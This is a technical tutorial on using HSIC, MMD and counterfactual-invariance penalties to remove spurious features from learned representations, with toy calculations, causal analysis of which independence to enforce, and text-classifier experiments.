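# Independence and counterfactual-invariance penalties for removing spurious features from learned representations, and when they can be trusted

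## Spurious features and the penalties meant to remove them

A spurious feature is a property of an input that is associated with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound basis for it. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, give the example of frogs. Many photographs of frogs show a swamp, so a classifier can label most of them correctly by recognising swamps, but it then fails on a frog in a desert. Researchers also call this problem shortcut learning, dataset bias or simplicity bias. Some remedies change the data, for example by collecting or generating images of frogs in deserts. The penalties covered here change the training objective instead. An independence penalty is an extra term that grows with the statistical dependence between the spurious feature and the model's predictions or internal features. A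 counterfactual-invariance penalty is meant to produce predictions that would stay the same if the spurious feature of an input were different.

The same problem occurs in medical imaging. In the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of disease. They trace such associations mostly to how people assemble datasets, which may over-represent some groups of examples or be small enough for chance patterns to look real. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which doesn't measure whether the model has a good reason for its answers. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out that if a highway in the background predicts "car" as well as the car body does, a model can use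 the highway alone and still score well on any test set drawn from the same source.

Larger models have not solved this problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68 on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. UrbanCars is a set of composite pictures in which the background and a second object can each point to the wrong type of car. On the group of these pictures where models did worst, the correlation between size and accuracy was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accuracy on that group correlated more strongly with the amount of training data, at 0.41. These correlations are loose evidence because the models differ in many ways besides size,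 but comparisons in which only size varied agree with them. The larger version averaged 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although its UrbanCars score rose about as often as it fell.

### The objective, and a toy dataset

Write X for the input, Y for the label and Z for the spurious feature. A network turns X into a vector of features, its representation φ(X), and computes a prediction f(X) from that vector. Training with a penalty minimises

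prediction loss + λ × penalty

where the weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. At very large λ the penalty is all that matters, and a predictor that gives every input the same answer satisfies any independence penalty perfectly, since a constant is independent of everything. A useful λ lies somewhere in between, and a penalty of zero is no achievement on its own.

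A small example shows why the extra term can help. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input consists of two features, also ±1. The core feature C agrees with Y 80% of the time, and the spurious feature S agrees with Y 90% of the time. C and S are independent given Y, so once the label is known, knowing whether C matches it doesn't help predict whether S does. Now suppose that at deployment S agrees with Y only 10% of the time, while C still agrees 80% of the time.

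| | Share of training data | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| C right, S right | 72% | 8% |
| C right, S wrong | 8% | 72% |
| C wrong, S right | 18% | 2% |
| C wrong, S wrong | 2% | 18% |

When C and S agree, the only sensible guess is the value they share. They disagree in 26% of the training data, and S is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements. The most accurate predictor in training therefore follows S whenever they disagree, so it is equivalent to a predictor that uses only S. It scores 90% in training and 10% after the shift, while a predictor that uses only C scores 80% in both.

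A network that outputs probabilities will make some use of C. The best probabilistic predictor adds log-odds of ln 9 (about 2.2) from S and ln 4 (about 1.4) from C, each with its own sign. Its average cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label) is 0.25 in training, against 0.50 for the best predictor based on C alone. After the shift, its loss is 1.51, more than twice the 0.69 of a coin flip, while the C-based predictor's loss stays at 0.50. If a penalty is zero for the C-based predictor, it makes training favor that predictor over the other only if λ times the other's penalty exceeds 0.25, the difference in their training losses.

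*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) includes an image experiment with nearly this structure. In its Colored MNIST data, each handwritten digit has a binary label that matches the digit's shape 75% of the time. The digit's colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another, and 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while the same kind of network trained on grey digits reached 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. The first network therefore seems to have relied heavily on colour, though not entirely, since predicting from colour alone would have given about 10% accuracy in the test.

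In the training column of the table, S is the better feature, and if the 90% held everywhere, discarding S would lower accuracy by ten points for no gain. That column alone therefore can't show that S is spurious. Calling a feature spurious requires a judgement from outside the data about which associations will last or which reasons are acceptable.

### Observing a feature and intervening on it

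That judgement is usually causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) uses the old example of storks, whose number in a region helps predict its birth rate even though bringing in more storks would not produce more babies. Observing a feature means sorting cases by the value they happen to have, while intervening means setting that value and leaving its causes unchanged. A feature can therefore predict an outcome even when intervening on the feature would not change the outcome at all.

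In the toy dataset, a predictor based on C alone is statistically dependent on S, even though changing S doesn't change its prediction. C and S agree in 74% of the training examples (72% plus 2%) because both follow Y, so when S = +1, C is usually +1 too. But if someone flips S by hand in a single example, C stays the same, and so does the prediction.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the second property. Let X(z) be the input that would have occurred had Z taken the value z, with all else fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, except with probability zero. In the paper's example, a tool that rates the sentiment of restaurant reviews should give the same rating when "tasty Mexican food" is changed to "tasty Indian food". The definition applies to each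 individual input, not to averages over many inputs.

Nobody observes both versions of the same input. A review has one cuisine in it, and while a program can swap a noun, it can't reliably change the tone of a whole document and keep everything else intact. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived independences that every counterfactually invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and penalised departures from them. Such an independence signature is necessary but not sufficient, because a predictor can satisfy it and still change when Z changes. The right independence depends on how the data came about, which takes four more terms to describe.

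Data are causal when the input causes the label, and anti-causal when the label causes the input. Shoppers read a product review before deciding whether to mark it "helpful", so the text is a cause of the number of helpful votes. In an anti-causal example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so a program that reads the digit infers a cause from its effect. The direction depends on how people collected the data, not on the task. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) sorts common language tasks this way. Data are causal if annotators read a text and then label it, and anti-causal if the label is something that existed before the text and led to it. A film review labelled with its author's own star rating is therefore anti-causal, while the same review with a paid annotator's rating is causal. Some datasets, especially in machine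 translation, mix the two directions.

The distinction matters because the process that turns a cause into its effect tends to stay the same when the frequency of the cause changes. People write sevens the same way whether sevens are common or rare. So in anti-causal data, the distribution of inputs given the label tends to stay the same, while the distribution of labels given the input changes. The toy dataset is most naturally read as anti-causal, with Y drawn first and C generated from it.

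If neither S nor Y causes the other, they can still be associated through confounding or selection. In confounding, they share a common cause. Veitch and colleagues imagine that people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothes, and that book buyers also give helpful votes more readily. Positive sentiment and helpfulness are then associated across the site, even though positive sentiment doesn't make a review more useful. In selection, the association arises from which cases enter the dataset. Suppose a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror is then associated with high ratings within the collection. Either mechanism can change from one site or collection to the next even if people write reviews in the same way, so an association found in one may vanish in another.

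### Kernels, MMD and HSIC

Penalising dependence requires a measure of it whose gradient can train a network. Covariance is enough for two features that each take only two values, like C and S, because zero covariance then implies independence. Features with more values can be dependent and still have zero covariance. For example, let u be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let v = u². Then u determines v, but their covariance is zero because the cases u = −1 and u = 1 cancel.

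Greenfeld and Shalit (2019), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, justify the standard repair by noting that two variables u and v are independent if the covariance between s(u) and t(v) is zero for all bounded continuous functions s and t, not just for u and v themselves. In the example, taking s(u) = u² and t(v) = v gives a covariance of 2/9, which reveals the dependence. Nobody can try every function one by one, but kernels can cover a very large family of them in a single calculation.

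A kernel k(a, b) is a similarity score for two objects that equals the inner product of their feature vectors. These vectors may have infinitely many coordinates, but we don't have to write them out because the calculations use only the score. The linear kernel on numbers is the product ab. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(a − b)²/(2σ²)), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. People often set σ² to the median squared distance between the data points.

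Averaging the feature vectors over a probability distribution gives one vector that stands for the distribution, its mean embedding. The maximum mean discrepancy, MMD, is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions P and Q. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the theory, gives the formula in terms of the kernel alone:

MMD² = E k(a, a′) − 2 E k(a, b) + E k(b, b′)

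where a and a′ are independent draws from P, and b and b′ are independent draws from Q. Similarity within each distribution counts for, similarity across them counts against. MMD is also the largest difference in average value between P and Q that any function in a certain bounded family can show, which is where the name comes from.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions MMD can detect. With the linear kernel, the mean embedding is the mean, so MMD is zero for any two distributions with equal means. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P and Q are the same. Gaussian and Laplacian kernels are characteristic, but linear and polynomial kernels are not. In the example above, u is always 0 when v = 0, and is −1 or 1 with equal chance when v = 1. Both distributions of u have mean zero,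 so the linear kernel gives an MMD of zero, while the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 gives an MMD² of about 0.35.

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005) introduced in *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms*, applies the same idea to dependence. Two variables are independent when their joint distribution equals the product of their separate distributions. HSIC is the squared MMD between the joint distribution and that product, computed with the product of the two variables' kernels. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Definitions differ, so it helps to check them before comparing values. Greenfeld and Shalit use the squared quantity, as does most work on penalties, but Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy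 Estimation*, define HSIC as the unsquared distance.

From a batch of m examples, the usual estimate is

HSIC ≈ tr(KHLH)/(m − 1)²

K is an m × m matrix whose entry (i, j) is the similarity of examples i and j in the first variable, and L holds the similarities in the second. H has 1 − 1/m on its diagonal and −1/m everywhere else. Multiplying K by H on both sides subtracts the row and column averages. An entry of HKH is therefore positive when two examples are more alike than is usual for them. The trace is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the centred K and the centred L. This sum is large when pairs of examples that are unusually alike in one variable are also unusually alike in the other.

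With Gaussian kernels and σ = 1 for both u and v, the population HSIC is a sum short enough to compute in full. The three possible values of u are equally likely, so the HSIC is the sum of products over a 3 × 3 matrix, divided by 9.

| Pair of u values | Entries | Centred K | Centred L | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 0 | 1 | 0.158 | 0.350 | 0.0551 |
| −1 with −1, 1 with 1 | 2 | 0.472 | 0.087 | 0.0825 |
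| 0 with −1 or 1 | 4 | −0.079 | −0.175 | 0.0551 |
| −1 with 1 | 2 | −0.393 | 0.087 | −0.0687 |

The contributions add up to 0.124, and dividing by nine gives an HSIC of about 0.014. The only negative contribution comes from the pair −1 and 1, which are far apart in u but identical in v. With linear kernels, HSIC would be the squared covariance, which is zero here.

When one variable has two values, HSIC is the squared MMD between the two groups times a constant. Here the constant is (1/3 × 2/3)² × 0.787, where 0.787 is the squared distance between the feature vectors of v = 0 and v = 1. Multiplying this constant by the squared MMD, 0.355, gives 0.0138 again. For a binary Z, MMD and HSIC penalties therefore measure the same thing on different scales.

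With a characteristic kernel, the population HSIC of dependent variables is above zero, but it can be too small to notice. With σ = 10 instead of 1, the Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, but over distances of 1 or 2 it is almost a parabola, and the population HSIC of u and v drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is effectively zero for an optimiser. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. Cribeiro-Ramallo and colleagues proved that under mild conditions no other estimator can improve on that rate. This is awkward when training recomputes the penalty on each small batch.

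### Which two quantities to make independent

HSIC can be applied to any pair of variables, and the choice of pair changes what a penalty of zero would show. The most direct choice pairs the prediction f(X) or the representation φ(X) with Z. This requires a recorded value of Z for every training example, such as the genre of each film or the sex of each job applicant. The penalty can be applied over the whole dataset or separately among examples that share a label. The difference is large in the toy dataset because C and S are independent given Y, so the penalty within labels does not discourage using C, while the penalty over the whole dataset does.

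Greenfeld and Shalit minimise the HSIC between the input X and the residual Y − f(X), so that the input gives no information about the size or direction of the model's error. This doesn't require recording Z or even knowing what it is. The method also targets a different failure, in which a model does much worse on some kinds of input than on others. It is meant for settings where the relation between input and label stays fixed and only the mix of inputs changes.

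Other designs split one network into a core branch, for the features that should drive the prediction, and a spurious branch, for the rest, and penalise dependence between the two. The penalty alone doesn't determine which features go in which branch, because the branches can be perfectly independent even if the core branch encodes the swamp and the spurious branch encodes the frog. Something else in the training has to assign the roles.

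Bahng and colleagues' method, ReBias, uses two separate models. It suits features that are hard to label but easy to make a model rely on. For example, no one can list every texture in a photo collection, but a network that sees only small patches of an image at a time has to rely mostly on texture. ReBias trains such a network, g, alongside the main model, f. Both learn the task, but g is trained to be as statistically dependent on f as possible, while f is trained to be independent of g. In a small synthetic problem with three classes, the spurious coordinate predicted the class perfectly in training, and g received only that coordinate. On balanced test data, an ordinary network scored 55% and one trained with the penalty scored 89%. Bahng and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a deliberately limited model may miss part of the bias and may also learn some of the genuine signal, which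 the penalty then pushes f to discard.

The common alternative to kernels for enforcing independence is an adversary, a second network trained to predict Z from φ(X) while the main network learns a representation that makes it fail. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, used an adversary to remove information about which of two datasets an input came from, so that a classifier trained on one dataset would work on the other. They trained both networks in a single pass by gradient reversal, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) had already described. A gradient reversal layer sits between the representation and the adversary and passes the features forward unchanged. During backpropagation, it multiplies the gradient by −λ, so the update that improves the adversary's prediction also shifts the representation to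 make Z harder to predict.

An adversary doesn't require the user to choose a kernel and bandwidth, but it does require a choice of architecture. If the adversary predicts Z no better than chance, φ(X) may contain no information about Z, or the adversary may have been too simple or trained too little to find it. For example, a linear classifier predicting v from u can do no better than to answer 1 every time, which is right in two cases out of three, even though u determines v exactly.

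## Text classifiers and the choice between two independence penalties

A counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy an independence condition, either over the whole dataset or only among examples that share a label. Veitch and colleagues worked out which condition applies to which kind of data. In one of their experiments, choosing the wrong one made a text classifier worse.

### Dividing a text by cause and effect

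A review has many properties, such as its topic, tone, length and quality of writing, and drawing a causal graph of them all would be impractical. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by noting that all that matters about a property is whether Z affects it and how it relates causally to Y. These two facts divide X into three parts, which we can call W, R and M.

| Part of X | Text causes label (Y = helpful votes, Z = sentiment) | Label causes text (Y = star rating, Z = film genre) |
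|---|---|---|
| W | Z doesn't affect it, but it may affect Y: the topic, perhaps | Depends on Y but not on Z: plain words of praise |
| R | Depends on Z and has no effect on Y: cheerful adjectives | Depends on Z but not on Y: mentions of zombies |
| M | Depends on Z and affects Y: length, if enthusiasts write more and readers value detail | Depends on both: "Adam Sandler", if he tends to appear in good comedies and bad films of other kinds |

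The division is used only in the proof, and training doesn't require or reveal which words belong to which part. If Z takes discrete values, W is well defined, and a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it is a function of W alone. Any independence between W and Z therefore also holds between Z and the predictions of every invariant predictor, so it is enough to work out when W and Z are independent.

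Ordinary training tends to produce a model that uses R because R reveals Z, which predicts Y in the training data, even though R has no causal link to Y. Whether the model should use M is less clear. If length really does make reviews more helpful, using it isn't obviously a mistake, so the analyst has to decide. Veitch and colleagues call the association between Y and Z purely spurious when W and Z together contain everything the text could reveal about Y. M then adds no further information about Y, so the analyst doesn't have to make that decision.

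### Three situations and their signatures

We need two rules to read independences off a causal graph. First, two variables linked by a chain of causes or by a common cause are dependent unless we hold the variable in the middle fixed. Second, two independent causes of a common effect stay independent until we hold that effect fixed. The signature theorem applies these rules to three situations.

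**When the label causes the text**, every invariant predictor satisfies conditional independence, meaning that f(X) is independent of Z given Y, because W is linked to Z only through Y. If horror films in a collection have higher ratings than romantic comedies, their reviews will contain more praise. But among five-star reviews, knowing the genre does not help predict the amount of plain praise. The conditional independence holds whether confounding or selection produced the association between genre and rating.

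**The text causes the label, with possible confounding but no selection.** In this case, a counterfactually invariant f satisfies marginal independence, meaning that f(X) is independent of Z over the whole dataset. W and the confounder are connected only through their common effect, Y, so they are independent as long as we don't condition on Y.

A small example shows how a conditional penalty can go wrong. Suppose half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Readers mark a review as helpful exactly when it is detailed or about a book. Book reviews are always upbeat, and all other reviews are downbeat. A predictor that uses only detail is invariant to tone, and it satisfies marginal independence because half of the upbeat reviews and half of the downbeat ones are detailed. Among the helpful reviews, however, only half of the upbeat ones are detailed, while all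 of the downbeat ones are, since a review that isn't about a book must be detailed to be marked helpful. A conditional penalty would therefore push the model away from using detail, even though it is a good feature.

**The text causes the label, with possible selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious.** The signature is again conditional independence. Selection is a common effect of Y and Z, and every example in the dataset has passed it, so we are already holding that effect fixed. This links Z to Y, and through Y to W. Holding Y fixed as well removes the link between Z and W. The association has to be purely spurious because otherwise Y would also be a common effect of W and M, and holding Y fixed would connect W to Z through M.

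The theorem has no signature for causal data with both confounding and selection.

### The two penalties, and a ceiling of 60%

For a binary Y and Z, Veitch and colleagues turn the two independences into penalties with MMD:

marginal penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1) )

conditional penalty = MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 0), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 0) ) + MMD( P(f(X) | Z = 0, Y = 1), P(f(X) | Z = 1, Y = 1) )

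With a characteristic kernel, each penalty is zero exactly when the corresponding independence holds. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the marginal penalty to reward models. When Z has many values, as response length does, it sorts the values into bins and adds up the MMD between every pair of bins.

The wrong independence penalty can penalize even a perfect predictor. Suppose a binary label is balanced and a spurious feature Z agrees with it 90% of the time, as S does in the toy dataset. Then 90% of examples with Z = 1 have the label 1, compared with 10% of those with Z = 0. A perfect predictor therefore predicts 1 for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, which is a large violation of marginal independence. It satisfies conditional independence because its predictions for examples with the same label don't vary with Z.

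A predictor that satisfies marginal independence must output 1 for the same share q of both groups. In the group with Z = 1, a share 0.9 of the labels are 1, so at least |0.9 − q| of the predictions are wrong. In the group with Z = 0, at least |q − 0.1| are wrong. These two error rates add up to at least 0.8 for any q. Because the groups are equally large, the overall error rate is at least 40%, and accuracy is at most 60%. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a predictor outputs 1 equally often in two groups, its error rates in the groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' shares of positive labels.

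How a predictor has to reach 60% accuracy is perhaps more worrying. With q = 0.5, it must reject four ninths of the true positives and accept no negatives when Z = 1. When Z = 0, it must accept all the true positives and four ninths of the negatives. It therefore has to detect Z and compensate for it. A predictor that uses only a perfect core feature can't do this, and can satisfy marginal independence only by ignoring the feature, which leaves it at 50%. So in anti-causal data, the marginal penalty can reward the sensitivity to Z that it was supposed to remove.

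The same ceiling applies in confounded causal data, but there it doesn't limit invariant predictors any further. In such data W is independent of Z but Y depends on Z, so W can't determine Y, and no invariant predictor could have been perfect anyway.

Using both penalties is worse than choosing one. Suppose f(X) satisfies both independences in the 90% example, and let A₁ and A₀ be its distributions among examples labelled 1 and 0. Conditional independence means that each distribution is the same for both values of Z. The distribution of f(X) is then 0.9A₁ + 0.1A₀ when Z = 1 and 0.1A₁ + 0.9A₀ when Z = 0. Marginal independence makes these two mixtures equal, so A₁ = A₀ and the predictions carry no information about the label. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves this for any features and any two groups with different label frequencies.

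They also derived a bound for predictors that partly violate the independence conditions. For yes-or-no predictions, the signal is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The signal in either group is at most (marginal violation + conditional violation) / (difference in label frequency). The marginal violation is the gap between the groups in how often the predictor says yes, and the conditional violation is the larger of the gaps between the groups in true-positive rate and false-positive rate. In the 90% example, a perfect predictor has a signal of 1 and a marginal violation of 0.8, which puts it on the bound. The 60% predictor is also on the bound, with a signal of 5/9 and a conditional violation of 4/9. Trained encoders tend to fall short of the bound. Matsui Smola and Smola tried three methods for learning fair features on income and criminal-justice data, and most of the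 results were well below it.

These results come from research on fairness, which uses the same criteria. If Z is a protected attribute such as sex, marginal independence is called demographic parity and conditional independence is called equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds as a way to let predictions depend on the attribute only through the true outcome. Counterfactual invariance corresponds to counterfactual fairness. On this reading, the causal structure determines, by the signature theorem, which of the two statistical criteria a counterfactually fair predictor must meet. Veitch and colleagues leave open whether anyone should choose a fairness criterion this way.

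### What carries over to a new domain

Invariance to Z is mainly useful if it helps when the data change. The domain-shift theorem covers changes between what Veitch and colleagues call causally compatible domains. These domains share a causal graph and the overall frequency of each label, but the distribution of the confounder or the rule for selecting examples may differ. For example, a shop might start to sell more books, or a film site might drop its minimum of 100 reviews.

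Take the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest squared-error or cross-entropy loss in the training domain. The theorem states that it also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in every causally compatible domain, provided that one of these conditions holds:

- the data are anti-causal;
- the data are causal, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
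- the data are causal, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the effects of W and the confounder U on the label are additive, so that Y = g(W) + h(U) + noise, where the noise averages zero for every value of W.

The proof starts from the best invariant predictor, which under either loss outputs the expected value of Y given W. In anti-causal data, Bayes' rule gives this value from the distribution of W given Y and the frequency of each label. Neither confounding nor selection alters that distribution, and the label frequencies are the same by definition, so the joint distribution of W and Y doesn't change. The predictor's loss therefore doesn't change either.

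Confounded causal data require additivity because the confounder could otherwise change W's effect on the label. Suppose detail makes a book review more helpful but makes no difference to a clothing review. How well detail predicts helpfulness then depends on the share of reviews that are about books, so a model trained on one shop's reviews can't learn the relation for a new shop with a different mix of products. If the effects are additive, a new mix only adds a constant to the expected label, and that constant must be zero when label frequencies are the same in both shops.

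The requirement of equal label frequencies is a real restriction. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which studies a different invariance method on text, points out that in anti-causal tasks the correct probability of a label given the text changes with the label's frequency, even if people write exactly as before. In the toy dataset, when C = +1 there is an 80% chance that Y = +1. If 10% of labels were positive instead of 50%, the correct figure would be 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. A predictor based on C alone would still output 80%, even though it does not use the spurious feature.

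The domain-shift theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another. A predictor that uses Z might still have a lower loss than all of them, so Veitch and colleagues also considered the minimax predictor, which has the smallest loss in its worst causally compatible domain. In general, it is not the invariant one. Suppose that X is a single bit that equals 1 only if both Y and Z are 1. Changing Z can change X, so an invariant predictor has to ignore X and give a constant answer. But X = 1 proves that Y = 1 in every domain, so ignoring X discards useful information.

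The two predictors are the same if the domain-shift conditions hold, the association is purely spurious, and there is overlap. Overlap means that Y and Z are discrete and no value of Z determines the label, so wherever some (z, y) occurs, the same z also occurs with a different label. The proof starts with a predictor that benefits from using Z and identifies the combinations of Z and Y for which using Z lowers the loss. It then constructs a domain by selecting examples with the same values of Z but with labels for which using Z raises the loss. Overlap guarantees that such examples exist. In the toy dataset, too, using S as well as C lowered the loss in training and raised it after the shift.

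How often this applies to real text is unclear. Purely spurious association is a strong assumption, and in the causal case the theory also requires W to be independent of Z in the observed data. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the marginal penalty will remove more than it should if topic and sentiment have a common cause of their own.

### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, with each penalty at a range of weights λ. They computed the MMD on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, using a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 10 and batches of 1,024 examples.

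The cleanest test uses an artificial Z. The task was to predict whether an Amazon review of clothing, shoes or jewellery gave a high rating (four or five stars) from its first twenty tokens. A coin flip determined Z, and Z determined a suffix on very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". (The altered words are "the" and "a" in the article, but "and" and "the" in its appendix.) The reviews were then resampled so that Z matched the label only 30% of the time. Swapping the suffixes produces the exact counterfactual of any review. The conditional penalty is the right one here because the rating precedes the review, and with it as few as 1.4% of predictions flipped after a swap. With the marginal penalty, the figure got no lower than 2.8%. The marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only at a very low accuracy. Part of the reason is probably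 that, with 30% agreement, the share of positive labels differs by 0.4 between the two groups, so a predictor that fully satisfies marginal independence can't exceed 80% accuracy.

In the more natural tests, Z was the sentiment of the review, measured by its star rating. The anti-causal task was to predict whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for instance, usually lack. The causal task was to predict whether readers found the review helpful. In both, the training data had Y = 1 for 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. The review text was natural, but Veitch and colleagues partly created this spurious association themselves. In the tag data, they did so by choosing which reviews to include. In the helpfulness data, they set different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews, so the same number of votes could count as helpful for one and not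 for the other.

Veitch and colleagues tested sensitivity by replacing positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa, which changes the sentiment crudely but preserves the sentence structure. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the tag data, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than no penalty did. This would be expected if the model had learned to detect sentiment in order to offset it, but the experiment doesn't establish the mechanism. The effect was also small. In their plot, the average change in predicted probability on the tag data is only about three or four percentage points for all models, compared with up to about ten on the helpfulness data.

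Next they varied the association in the test data from its training value of 0.3 up to 0.8, where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones have Y = 1. They kept the label balanced throughout, which made these domains causally compatible. The accuracy of the unpenalised models fell steeply, to below chance on the helpfulness task at 0.8. Models with a low value of the matching MMD lost much less accuracy. They were somewhat less accurate than the unpenalised models at 0.3, as expected, because they had given up a feature that helped prediction there.

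The last test used a spurious association that was already in the data. MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference dataset, contains pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). Annotators were given the first sentence and a label and wrote a second sentence to fit, so the data are anti-causal. When asked for a contradiction, they often used words like "never" or "nobody", and a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever such a word appears. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) divides MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of label and presence or absence of negation, and measures accuracy in the group where it is lowest.

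The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty gave no improvement over ordinary training. The models that Veitch and colleagues plotted have overall accuracies between about 75% and 82%, but their worst-group accuracies range more widely, from roughly 50% to 75%. They tried values of λ up to 128, and when λ was too large, the model predicted the same label for every input. Such a model has a penalty of zero, but its worst-group accuracy is also zero because it misclassifies every example of the other two labels.

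MNLI also shows how little data the conditional penalty may have. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the training set in the standard six-group split has 206,175 examples, of which 1,521 are entailments with a negation word. A random batch of 1,024 would contain seven or eight of these on average, from which the penalty has to estimate a distribution of predictions.

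### Tests beyond text

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, also concluded that the penalty should match the causal structure of the data, and extended this result to several spurious features at once. They added a mechanism that the theory for text does not cover, in which the label influences the spurious feature. For example, the makers of Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures of birds, chose a land or water background according to the type of bird. Conditional independence is the right constraint for this mechanism and for selection, while marginal independence is still the right one for confounding in causal data. No single constraint is therefore valid for every dataset, and Kaur and colleagues argue that this is why methods with a fixed constraint do well on some benchmarks and badly on others.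 In tests on synthetic data, with one dataset for each mechanism, the conditional constraint did better under selection and when the label influenced the feature, and the marginal constraint did better under confounding.

They compared constraints more closely on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. In the training data, lighting was associated with category at a strength of 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the domain. In the test data, the two were unrelated. All four penalties in the table use the MMD between lighting conditions and differ only in what they hold fixed.

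| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Penalty over the whole dataset | 72.7% |
| Penalty within each domain | 76.2% |
| Penalty within each label | 79.7% |
| Penalty within each label and domain | 85.4% |

Even the wrong penalties beat ordinary training here, so a mismatch isn't always harmful, but they were much more sensitive to λ. As λ rose from 1 to 100, accuracy with the penalty within domains alone dropped below 40%, while accuracy with the correct penalty barely changed. Holding the domain fixed helped because the domains contained different toys, which linked the core features to the domain. The absolute accuracies may not carry over to a truly new domain, because Kaur and colleagues chose hyperparameters using validation data from the test distribution, which wouldn't be available there.

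Their method requires the user to state how each spurious feature came to be associated with the label. The user can infer this using data from several domains only under special conditions, such as when every relevant feature is recorded and the core features have the same distribution in every domain. Otherwise, the user needs to know how the data was collected.

Even the correct penalty can fail if the model is too flexible. A model that gets every training label right gives the same answer to all training examples with the same label, so a conditional penalty on those answers has nothing to correct, even if the model used Z. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved a strong version of this for linear classifiers with many more dimensions than examples. In some settings, any learning method that separates the training data with a positive margin will, with probability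 at least 99%, do no better than chance when the spurious association takes its worst value. An invariant classifier that fits the training data perfectly exists in these settings, but no method can reliably pick it out from the others that fit.

In simulations by Wald and colleagues, five methods for learning invariant predictors, including an MMD penalty, clearly beat ordinary training when there were few dimensions. With enough dimensions, all five fitted the training data perfectly and their advantage disappeared. A fairness penalty on Waterbirds likewise stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit every training example. Wald and colleagues avoided this by first training a separate classifier for each background without a penalty, then applying the penalty only while learning how to weight the two classifiers' outputs. With just two weights to learn, the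 model could no longer fit every example, and the penalty reduced the gap in false-negative rates by an average of 20% however many features there were. The BERT models may have avoided the problem because Veitch and colleagues stopped training once the loss on held-out data stopped improving, which makes a perfect fit less likely.

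## Predictions that are independent of a feature and still change with it

A predictor can satisfy the right independence signature exactly and still not be counterfactually invariant. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) gives an example with two fair coins, Z and U. The outcome is Z XOR U, which is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. We can treat this outcome as the output of a classifier whose input shows both coins.

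| Z | U | Prediction | Prediction if Z is flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The four rows are equally likely. The prediction is 1 with probability 1/2 whether Z is 0 or 1, so it is independent of Z. An HSIC or MMD penalty on it would be zero with any kernel, and an adversary could guess Z from it no better than chance. Yet flipping Z changes the prediction in every row. If the label comes from a third, independent coin, the prediction is also independent of Z given the label, so the conditional penalty is zero too.

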